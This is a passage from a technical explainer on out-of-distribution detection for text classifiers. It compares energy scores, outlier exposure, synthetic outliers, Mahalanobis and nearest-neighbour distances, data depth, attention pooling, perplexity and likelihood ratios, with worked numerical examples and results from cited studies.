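The second row is the first with 3 subtracted from each logit, so the two rows' top probabilities match at every temperature. The last column is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which is log(54.60 + 2.72 + 1.00) = log 58.32 = 4.07 for the first row and log(2.72 + 0.14 + 0.05) = log 2.90 = 1.07 for the second. This number depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards.

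Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, built a detector from it. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

and usually set T to 1. Low energy marks a normal input and high energy an unusual one. The two scores are closely related, because

log MSP(x) = z_max + E(x).

This gives 4 − 4.07 = −0.07 for the first row and 1 − 1.07 = −0.07 for the second. The subtraction in the softmax cancels the large logit that makes the first input look normal.

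A text gets high energy when no class has a large logit, as in the second row. In the third row, the scores conflict in the other direction. Two classes have equally large logits, so the top probability is low and an MSP detector may flag the text, but its energy is even lower than that of the first, which marks it as more normal. The energy score seems right for a film review with strong praise and strong criticism, which is hard to label but ordinary.

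The usual training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy score depends on. The loss uses only the softmax probabilities, and these stay the same when every logit rises or falls by the same amount. This leaves a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of normal inputs by raising the logit of the correct class. With two classes, energy may add no information beyond the top probability. If the logits always sum to zero, as in (2, −2) and (3, −3), the two scores rank texts identically. Real classifiers may come close to this, because the loss pushes the two logits in opposite directions with equal force. This may be one reason why energy had no clear advantage in Baran and colleagues' background-shift tests, where every classifier had two labels.

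*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) derives the same identity for classifiers that sort user requests, and presents it as a proof that energy outperforms the softmax score. The identity proves only that the scores differ, so experiments are needed to show which one ranks texts better.

Liu and colleagues tested energy on images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, energy cut the share of OOD images let through from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. Average AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets.

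Energy-based detectors miss OOD text that contains strong cues for any class. If "superb" gives the hotel question a large positive logit, the question's energy is also low.

### Training with outliers

The methods so far leave the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure instead shows it examples of unusual text and trains it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

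average over training texts of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x′)].

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the correct label y gets a high probability. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all K classes. With two classes, an outlier given probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.95 and 0.05 adds 1.52. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and was 1 in the text experiments. After training, the detector uses the maximum softmax probability as before.

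The outliers were Wikipedia sentences, and none of the ten OOD test sets for each classifier came from Wikipedia. The classifiers were small recurrent networks. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 0.827 to 0.977 for newsgroup topics, from 0.821 to 0.993 for question types and from 0.616 to 0.893 for SST movie reviews. With the threshold set to catch 90% of OOD texts, the share of normal movie reviews wrongly flagged as OOD fell from 74.9% to 27.3%.

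On IMDB, one of the ten test sets for the SST classifier, the AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.859. Wikipedia sentences differ from SST reviews in subject and style, and the loss does not determine which difference should lower the confidence. A developer who wants to keep IMDB reviews would see much of this gain as an increase in false alarms.

The choice of outliers matters in several ways:

- **Realism.** Normal images with random noise added did not help with new kinds of anomaly, because the classifier memorised the noise. Images from a generative network helped less than real ones. For one image classifier they gave an AUROC of 0.896, and real images gave 0.972.
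- **Variety.** Outliers from 30 image classes worked better than outliers from 10, but going beyond 50 added almost nothing.
- **Closeness to the training data.** Text detectors improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal texts. Otherwise the classifier could tell the two apart by some easy cue and learn little else.

The exact source seems less important. Books from Project Gutenberg gave the SST classifier an average AUROC of 0.901, slightly better than Wikipedia.

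Liu and colleagues made a version for the energy score. It adds a penalty when a normal input's energy is above one limit or an outlier's energy is below another:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

Unlike the ordinary loss, this penalty depends on the level of the logits. On images, it reduced the share of OOD inputs let through to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

Both versions lower confidence on text that shares some feature with the outliers, but a classifier can remain confidently wrong about text without those features. A movie review with two words swapped for synonyms does not resemble a Wikipedia sentence, so there is little reason to expect this training to lower the classifier's confidence on it.

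### Outliers written by a language model

Suitable outliers can be hard to find, particularly ones close to the training data. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B Instruct to write them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. For text from the same domain but with different classes, they put normal examples in the prompt as demonstrations. For text from a different domain, they had the model write a few seed examples first, then used those as demonstrations in a second prompt. They filtered out texts that were invalid, repetitive, too long or too short.

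Abbas and colleagues then trained Llama-2 13B, a much larger model than BERT, to classify text as positive, negative or OOD. For the confidence methods, they used a two-class version trained only on normal text. These methods included maximum softmax probability, energy, ReAct and DICE. ReAct caps unusually large activations near the end of the network, while DICE ignores the network's less important weights. Both then compute an energy score. The team also trained a three-class model on real OOD text, as an ideal that developers can rarely reach.

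The normal data came from either Civil Comments, a set of toxic and non-toxic public comments from news sites, or BeaverTails, a set of harmful and harmless chatbot exchanges. In BeaverTails, one kind of harm, non-violent unethical behaviour, served as normal data and others served as OOD. The table shows the percentage of OOD texts each detector let through when it accepted 95% of normal texts.

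| Normal data | OOD data | MSP | Energy | ReAct | DICE | Synthetic outliers | Real OOD text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K (school maths) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | MBPP (Python problems) | 100.0 | 80.8 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | SST-2 (movie reviews) | 92.3 | 70.4 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (statements about minorities) | 92.8 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
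| BeaverTails | GSM8K | 91.4 | 47.4 | 24.5 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| BeaverTails | MBPP | 98.6 | 34.6 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

The ninth pair tested a reward model, which scores chatbot replies. A detector had to tell ordinary chat from maths and code, and it was right 94.8% of the time with synthetic outliers and 95.2% with real ones. There were no confidence methods to compare it with.

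The maximum softmax probability performed very poorly, even on maths problems. Its AUROC on the first pair was 0.411, so the toxicity classifier was usually more confident about maths problems than about news comments. This result depends partly on what counts as out-of-distribution, because a maths problem is non-toxic. Abbas and colleagues still want to detect such texts so that the texts can skip a filter they don't need.

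Synthetic outliers did much better than the confidence methods on all eight pairs, but the comparison favors them. The confidence methods had no information about OOD text, while Abbas and colleagues made separate synthetic sets to stand in for particular test sets, such as GSM8K and ToxiGen. A developer would have to guess the kind of text in advance. One experiment suggests that the guess need not be exact, since a detector trained on synthetic versions of those two sets caught every Python problem. Abbas and colleagues did not compare their outliers with ordinary text such as Wikipedia sentences, so the results don't show whether the language model was necessary.

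On the hardest pairs, with sexual content, drugs and weapons as OOD, the detector still let through more than half of the OOD texts. Its accuracy on normal text was also lower, at 68.9% compared with 83.5% for the two-class model. Keeping the original classifier and training a separate detector avoids that loss of accuracy. On Civil Comments and SST-2, this arrangement let through 8.1% of OOD texts and left accuracy unchanged.

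The top probability can still help reduce a classifier's errors. Abbas and colleagues discarded the texts each method rated most suspicious, then measured how often a two-class model erred on the rest. On the two pairs within BeaverTails, discarding by top probability led to slightly fewer errors than discarding by the synthetic detector. Yet when each method discarded a fifth of all texts from the first pair, top probability removed only 27% of the OOD texts, while the synthetic detector removed 44%. Abbas and colleagues explain that top probability also removed many normal texts with low confidence, which they call a mistake. But discarding those texts makes sense if the main goal is fewer wrong answers.

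## How do detectors measure distance from the training data?

Distance-based detectors use a text's embedding rather than the logits computed from that embedding. They compare it with the embeddings of the training texts and flag the text if it is far from all of them. The question "Which superb hotels allow dogs?" may fall on the "positive" side of a movie-review classifier's boundary and still be far from every review in the training data.

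### The Mahalanobis distance

Most of these detectors start from the Mahalanobis distance. A developer builds one in four steps:

1. Run every training text through the classifier and keep its embedding h, usually the one that feeds the logits.
2. Average the embeddings in each class c to get the class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix S of what remains: S = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training texts.
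4. For a new text, compute the squared distance to each class mean and keep the smallest: D²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The diagonal entries of S are the variances in each direction, and the other entries show which directions vary together. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where normal texts vary little.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and there is a single class, with its mean at (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between the dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is then a²/4 + b²/0.25. The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, so its distance is 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9, so its distance is 3. The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance (1.5 compared with 3), but it is more unusual because the training texts vary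 much less along the second dimension.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together and the second point breaks that pattern.

The distance can also separate texts that get the same softmax probabilities. For example, if two classes have means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and variances of 1, a softmax classifier fitted to them gives the points (2, 0) and (2, 5) the same top probability, 0.9997, because only the first coordinate helps to tell the classes apart. However, (2, 0) is at distance 0 from its class mean, while (2, 5) is at distance 5.

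### One score for stray and adversarial images

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced this score for image classifiers, to detect both OOD and adversarial images. Most papers at the time tested only one of the two.

Their justification starts from a classifier in which every class is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same covariance. Expanding the squared distance gives

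hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the model turns densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in h, as in a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues infer that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too, but the inference is weak because a softmax layer can be applied to embeddings with any distribution. Their better evidence is that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the softmax.

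They also changed each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, much as ODIN changes pixels to raise the top probability. Finally, they computed the distance at several layers of the network and combined the results in a weighted sum.

The refinements account for much of the Mahalanobis distance's performance. In one test, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) received photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32.5% of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 54.5%, and ODIN detected 86.6%. The Mahalanobis distance outperformed ODIN only with refinements, detecting 92.3% with the pixel changes and 96.4% with both refinements.

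The layer weights have to be fitted on examples of the anomaly, so the framework uses the same kind of score for each threat but different weights. For OOD images, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on a validation set of 1,000 normal images and 1,000 from the OOD dataset in question. For adversarial images, they used a tenth of the test images, in normal, randomly noisy and attacked versions.

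They tested four attacks that use the classifier's gradients to alter pixels. FGSM takes a single large step, BIM takes many small ones, DeepFool searches for the nearest class boundary, and CW (Carlini-Wagner) searches for a small change that causes an error. To test whether weights learned on one attack work on the others, they also trained the detector on FGSM alone. The table gives AUROC for one of their two network designs.

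| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained on this attack | CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM | SVHN, trained on this attack | SVHN, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.954 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.957 | 0.722 |
| CW | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.867 |

The weights carried over well to BIM, a repeated version of FGSM, but much less well to DeepFool. Weights fitted to FGSM images also worked for some OOD images but not others. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the detector caught 91.9% of house numbers when its weights were fitted to house numbers, but 41.9% when they were fitted to FGSM images. A developer who doesn't know the attack or the OOD images in advance will probably get results closer to the lower figures.

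None of this involved text, which has no direct counterpart to pixel changes. An image attack can also spread small changes over the whole picture, while a word-substitution attack leaves most words unchanged. The paper is good evidence that, with suitable training, one kind of score can respond to both sorts of anomaly in images.

### From images to user requests

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin et al., 2021) applied the distance to intent classification. Its detector used the plain score from step 4, which has no layer weights to train, so it needed no OOD examples.

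The team used three datasets. CLINC150, the collection by Larson and colleagues, has 150 intents. ROSTD has OOD requests that are mostly vague, subjective or very emotional. SNIPS has only seven intents, some of which the team held out as OOD. The table compares two scores from the same RoBERTa classifiers, averaged over ten runs. "False alarms" is the share of normal requests flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD requests.

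| Dataset | AUROC, softmax probability | AUROC, Mahalanobis | False alarms, softmax probability | False alarms, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 25.5% | 12.3% |

The gains in AUROC look small because the baseline was already high, but false alarms fell by about 40% on CLINC150 and by more on the other two datasets. The SNIPS figures vary a lot between runs, depending on which intents the team held out.

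How well the distance works depends on the quality of the embeddings. When an older convolutional network replaced RoBERTa, the distance outperformed the softmax probability on CLINC150 and ROSTD but scored lower on SNIPS, at 0.871 compared with 0.937.

Podolskiy and colleagues examined the geometry of RoBERTa's embeddings to find out why the model suits the method. After fine-tuning on CLINC150, the 150 class means were nearly at right angles to each other and almost equally long, and each request was close to the mean of its class. The normal requests therefore occupied only about as many dimensions as there were classes, far fewer than the embedding has. They varied very little in the remaining dimensions, where OOD requests did move. Any movement there adds a lot to the distance, like the step to (0, 1.5) in the first example. RoBERTa without fine-tuning did not show this pattern. Euclidean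 distance, which treats every dimension alike, did far worse.

The detector mostly made errors on requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which the assistant cannot do. The study did not include adversarial text, but these errors suggest the detector would have difficulty with it, since a request with one word swapped for a near-synonym should be even closer to a known intent than these requests were.

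Estimating a large covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. Five examples of each of 150 intents give 750 texts, and subtracting the 150 class means leaves at most 600 independent differences. That is fewer than the 768 dimensions, so the matrix has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) addresses this case with a shrinkage estimate, which blends the measured covariance with a simpler matrix to make it stable. Podolskiy and colleagues found an easier remedy, which was to measure distance from a single mean for all the training data. This was about as accurate as using separate class means and lost less accuracy as the training set shrank.

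### Pulling each class together

If tight clusters make the distance work, a developer can train the classifier to produce tighter ones. Zhou and colleagues did this by adding a contrastive term to the ordinary training loss. For two texts in the same class, the term is the squared distance between their embeddings, so training pulls them together. For two texts in different classes, it is

max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_j‖²),

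which pushes them apart until their squared distance reaches a margin ξ. With no OOD texts to tune the margin on, they set it for each batch to the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class.

The table shows averages over four datasets. RoBERTa was trained on each in turn, with texts from other tasks used as OOD. "Missed" is the share of OOD texts the detector lets through when it accepts 95% of normal texts.

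| Training | Score | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax probability | 0.941 | 35.0% |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 0.985 | 7.3% |
| With contrastive term | Softmax probability | 0.930 | 33.7% |
| With contrastive term | Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the softmax probability with the distance. The contrastive term removes much of the remaining error without noticeably reducing accuracy on normal text, but it hardly helps detectors that use the softmax probability. Replacing this term with a better-known contrastive loss, which compares angles and has no margin, raised the share of OOD texts that the Mahalanobis detector missed from 7.3% to 10.5%.

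Neither change helped much in detecting new classes from the same source. On held-out newsgroup topics, the two together raised the AUROC only from 0.764 to 0.785. The training loss can only separate classes that are in the training data, so an unseen topic doesn't form its own cluster.

### Nearest neighbours and untouched embeddings

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms one oval cloud. Suppose a class has two groups of texts, around (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its mean is (1, 1), so a text at that point gets a distance of zero even though no training text is nearby.

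A nearest-neighbour detector does not make this assumption. It scales every embedding to length 1 and scores a new text by its distance to the k-th closest training text. In the example, the text at (1, 1) is about 0.77 from either group after scaling, so the detector can flag it. But the developer has to store and search the training embeddings, whereas the Mahalanobis detector keeps only the means and one matrix.

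*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tests both distances on RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model has not been trained on the task, and the normal texts serve only as reference points. The table compares AUROC without fine-tuning and with ordinary fine-tuning for some of the pairs.

| Normal data | OOD data | Neighbours, fine-tuned | Neighbours, pretrained only | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, pretrained only |
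|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroups | IMDB reviews | 0.951 | 0.988 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| Newsgroups | CLINC150 requests | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.865 | 0.967 | 0.893 | 0.996 |
| News categories | Other news categories | 0.925 | 0.816 | 0.877 | 0.550 |

The pretrained model detected text from another source almost perfectly. With newsgroup posts as normal data and RTE as OOD, it missed none of the OOD texts when accepting 95% of normal ones, while the best fine-tuned model missed 24.8%. On new categories from the same news source, fine-tuned models did better, and the Mahalanobis distance on pretrained embeddings barely beat guessing.

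Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the embeddings cluster. A pretrained model puts texts from one source in one cluster, so text from another source is easy to spot, but text on a new topic from the same source falls inside the cluster. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by class. This helps with new topics, but text from other sources then tends to fall between the class clusters instead of well outside them.

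This also resolves an apparent conflict with Podolskiy and colleagues, who found fine-tuning essential. Their OOD requests, like their normal ones, were short messages to an assistant, so source did little to distinguish the two. The near-perfect scores, by contrast, come from dataset pairs that differ in many ways, including length for IMDB and SST-2.

A pretrained model cannot classify the texts it accepts, so a system would need a second, fine-tuned model to do so. Uppaal and colleagues found that detection got worse as fine-tuning went on, so they suggest stopping it early as a compromise. GNOME, a detector from 2023, combines a score from the pretrained embeddings with one from the fine-tuned embeddings to cover both semantic and background shift.

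The strength of the pretrained embeddings does little to help detect adversarial reviews. Apart from a few words, these come from the same source as the normal reviews, so a detector that mainly recognises sources has little to distinguish them by.

### All layers and data depth

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* changes both the embedding and the score. Its detector, TRUSTED, averages a text's embeddings over all the network's layers, on the grounds that every layer carries useful information. It then measures how central that average is among the training texts with the same predicted label.

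This kind of centrality measure is called a data depth. Points in the middle of the data have a high depth, and points near the edge or outside have a low one. The formula 1/(1 + D²) converts the Mahalanobis distance D into a depth, which is 0.31 for the point (3, 0) in the first example and 0.10 for (0, 1.5).

TRUSTED uses a different measure, the integrated rank-weighted depth. It draws a random direction and projects the new text and the training texts onto it, which gives each text a position on a line. It then finds the share of training texts on each side of the new text and keeps the smaller share. The depth is the average of these smaller shares over many directions. If 40 of 100 training texts are below the new text in one direction and 2 are below it in another, the shares are 0.40 and 0.02, and their average is 0.21. The depth cannot exceed 0.5, and a text beyond all the training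 texts in every direction gets 0.

This avoids several weaknesses of the Mahalanobis distance. It doesn't require inverting a matrix, which is slow for long embeddings and unstable with little data, and it doesn't rely on the mean and covariance to describe the data's shape.

Averaging over all directions also changes which texts count as unusual. For a Gaussian cloud with variances of 4 and 0.25, the average depth is about 0.11 at (3, 0) and 0.23 at (0, 1.5). The depth therefore ranks (3, 0) as more unusual, while Mahalanobis distance ranks (0, 1.5) as more unusual. This happens because most random directions include some of the large variance, which masks the small step. If an anomaly shows up mainly in directions where normal texts barely vary, as Podolskiy and colleagues found for OOD requests, the depth could be less sensitive to it.

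Despite this trade-off, the detector improved on the previous best AUROC by an average of 3 percentage points across about 51,000 configurations. These included BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, eight datasets, and several random seeds and training checkpoints. Mahalanobis scores changed noticeably between checkpoints of the same model, so a comparison on a single trained model can favour a method by luck.

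Researchers later built two relatives of these scores specifically for adversarial text, robust density estimation and halfspace-mass depth.

### Pooling tokens by attention

Detectors that average over tokens lose information about which tokens were in the text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with artificial two-token sequences in which each token has two features. Normal sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while anomalous sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

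Their detector replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a query vector w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β · zᵀw), so tokens that point the same way as the query count for more. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens in the normal sequence have dot products with w of 2 and −2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average is (0.96, 0.96). In the anomalous sequence, both dot products are 0, the weights are equal, and the average is still (0, 0).

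The detector pools the tokens of the whole training set in the same way to get a reference point, then measures the squared difference between the pooled sequence and that point along w. In the example, this is 0 for the normal sequence and about 3.7 for the anomalous one. The full method adds up these squared differences for many queries. With β = 0, every token has the same weight, and if there are also as many queries as dimensions, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

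Hofmann and colleagues tested it on models that summarise and translate, which have no fixed list of classes. The summariser was trained on BBC news. The table shows the percentage of OOD texts that the detector misses when it uses embeddings of the input text and accepts 95% of normal texts. Deep SVDD, the strongest earlier method here on average, trains a small network to map normal inputs close to a single point.

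| OOD text | Mahalanobis | Neighbours | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2 | 99.4 | 74.2 | 12.9 |
| Articles from other news outlets | 64.0 | 88.5 | 36.1 | 5.8 |
| Reddit posts | 2.4 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 39.7 | 60.6 | 27.8 | 4.7 |

The improvement is largest on news from other outlets, which is the text most like the training data. Translation was much harder, where the best earlier method, perplexity, missed 77.1% on average and AP-OOD still missed 70.4%.

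### Could averaging hide a changed word?

The artificial sequences show that averaging can hide an anomaly, but both tokens in each sequence are out of place. The summarisation and translation tests use whole texts from other sources. Neither set of tests includes a normal sentence with one altered word, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding.

If a swap changes one token's embedding and leaves the others alone, the average over L tokens moves by 1/L of that change. The averages of normal texts also vary less as texts get longer, so the shift shrinks more slowly relative to this normal spread. If tokens varied independently, the ratio of shift to spread would shrink by the square root of L, or about 3 times for a 10-token review and 16 times for a 250-token one. By this argument, a single swap should be harder to detect in a long review than in a short one.

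The sum is more complicated for a transformer because every layer mixes information between tokens, so a swap also moves the other tokens' embeddings. However long the text is, a successful attack must also move the embedding that feeds the logits across the boundary between two classes. That shift may be small if the original text was already close to the boundary.

Averaging over layers could also dilute the change. If a near-synonym shifts only the last of twelve layers, the average contains a twelfth of that shift. Averaging loses nothing if the shift is similar in every layer. Measuring each layer separately would show which happens.

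A distance detector can miss even a large shift because it measures the distance to the nearest class mean, which may not be the mean of the correct class. In the earlier example, let the class with its mean at (−2, 0) be "negative" reviews and the class with its mean at (2, 0) be "positive" ones. An attack that moves a positive review from (2, 0) to (−1.8, 0) leaves it 0.2 from the negative mean, where it looks like an ordinary negative review. Word-substitution attacks usually stop as soon as the label changes, so the altered review may end up just past the boundary, at (−0.1, 0), which is 1.9 from the nearest mean. Contrastive training would help in that case by widening the gap between the classes.

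Attention pooling may not solve the problem of word swaps either. AP-OOD can learn its queries from normal text alone, and it gives little weight to a token that resembles none of them. It might then detect the absence of a familiar word but not the strange word that replaced it.

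## How do detectors use the probability of the text itself?

A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, so a detector can flag text that is improbable as a whole. This method needs no class labels or classifier. A swapped word that barely changes an averaged embedding might still stand out as one very improbable token.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama work from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. At each position, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of the whole text, called its likelihood, is the product

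p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1}).

Each factor is at most 1, so long texts have tiny likelihoods whatever they are about. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of "A film worth seeing" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 0.001^(−1/4), or 5.6. This is about the uncertainty of a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens at each step.

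Averaging doesn't remove the effect of rare wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that perplexities from OLMo, a language model with public training data, were highly correlated with counts of short word sequences in that data. A movie review that names an obscure director is therefore likely to have high perplexity, although it is in-distribution. "The food was good and the staff were friendly" comes from another source, but even a model tuned on movie reviews may give it a fairly high probability because its wording is so common.

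A model that writes text can also compute the perplexity of its own output, which is closer to a confidence score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that this perplexity is a poor detector for summarisation and translation. A news summariser's output had lower perplexity for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than for articles from its own training source.

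### One changed word in a long text

If "flick" replaces "film" and the second probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while the others stay the same, perplexity rises from 5.6 to 17.8. In a 160-token review, the same hundredfold drop multiplies perplexity by 100^(1/160), or about 1.03. Perplexity probably varies by much more than 3% among ordinary reviews, so a detector that relies on it should miss most single-word swaps in long texts.

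*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result about model evaluation. If a model predicts a long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model still predicts incorrectly.

An experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also suggests that the amount of unusual text matters. Arora and colleagues appended unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, using one source for the normal examples and another for the OOD ones. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added passages grew from 25 to 200 words.

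Attacks on long texts usually change more than one word, though. If a fraction r of the tokens each become 100 times less probable, perplexity is multiplied by 100^r, regardless of text length. TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews, which would raise perplexity by about 32%. Whether that increase is detectable depends on how much perplexity varies among normal reviews.

This calculation ignores that an odd word can also make the words after it less probable, which would help the detector. It also ignores that an attacker can make detection harder by choosing substitutes that have high probability under the language model. Researchers have measured perplexity directly on word-substitution attacks, and others have used it to filter prompts to chat models.

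### Dividing by a second model

A likelihood ratio compares two language models, one tuned on the training domain and one general:

S(x) = p_general(x) / p_tuned(x)

Its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

log S(x) = Σ_t [log p_general(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − log p_tuned(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})].

The score is high when tuning has made the text less probable, or has helped it less than it helped normal text. Here are two invented texts of ten tokens each:

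| Text | General model | Tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review that names an obscure director | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.0001 |
| Restaurant review in everyday words | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ | 100 |

Judged by the tuned model alone, the movie review looks far more unusual than the restaurant review. Perplexity would give the same ranking because the texts have the same length. But tuning made the movie review 10,000 times more probable and the restaurant review 100 times less probable, so the ratio correctly flags the restaurant review as out-of-distribution.

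*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains the cancellation by splitting a text into background B and foreground F. In the notation used here,

S(x) = [p_general(B) · p_general(F)] / [p_tuned(B) · p_tuned(F)] ≈ p_general(F) / p_tuned(F).

The background terms cancel if both models give B about the same probability. If the second model is a general language model, B is whatever tuning leaves unchanged, such as how rare a name is or the grammar of English.

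Theory also supports using a ratio. If the probabilities of normal and OOD text were both known exactly, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test could catch more OOD texts at the same false positive rate than a threshold on p_out(x)/p_in(x). In practice, developers don't know p_out and must use a substitute. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that p_out is the same for every string, which is a poor description of what people write.

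*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) used the idea on images and genetic sequences. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, then applied it to requests for a digital assistant, which they believed was a first for text. Their models were small recurrent networks. They trained the second model on the same requests as the first, but gave each word a 50% chance of being replaced by a random word. They tried drawing the random words uniformly, in proportion to frequency, and in proportion to the square root of frequency.

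On SNIPS, with some intents held out, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.817 and the ratios scored 0.900 to 0.940. On ROSTD, a set of OOD requests that Gangal and colleagues collected, plain likelihood scored 0.954. Only the square-root ratio improved on it, with 0.964, and all three ratios raised more false alarms than plain likelihood when the threshold caught 95% of OOD requests. These results don't support Gangal and colleagues' conclusion that ratios always beat plain likelihood.

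Class labels can also improve detection. A generative classifier uses a language model to learn p(x | y), the probability of a text given its class, and computes the text's likelihood as Σ_y p(x | y) p(y). This raised AUROC on ROSTD to 0.974, and to 0.982 with the best likelihood ratio.

### Llama and Mistral as detectors

Developers now often already have a general model and a tuned copy of it. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to a text. Earlier work with GPT-2 had found this ratio worse than a contrastive method, and they wanted to see whether larger models would change that. They tuned Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on unlabeled normal text using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves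 the original weights fixed.

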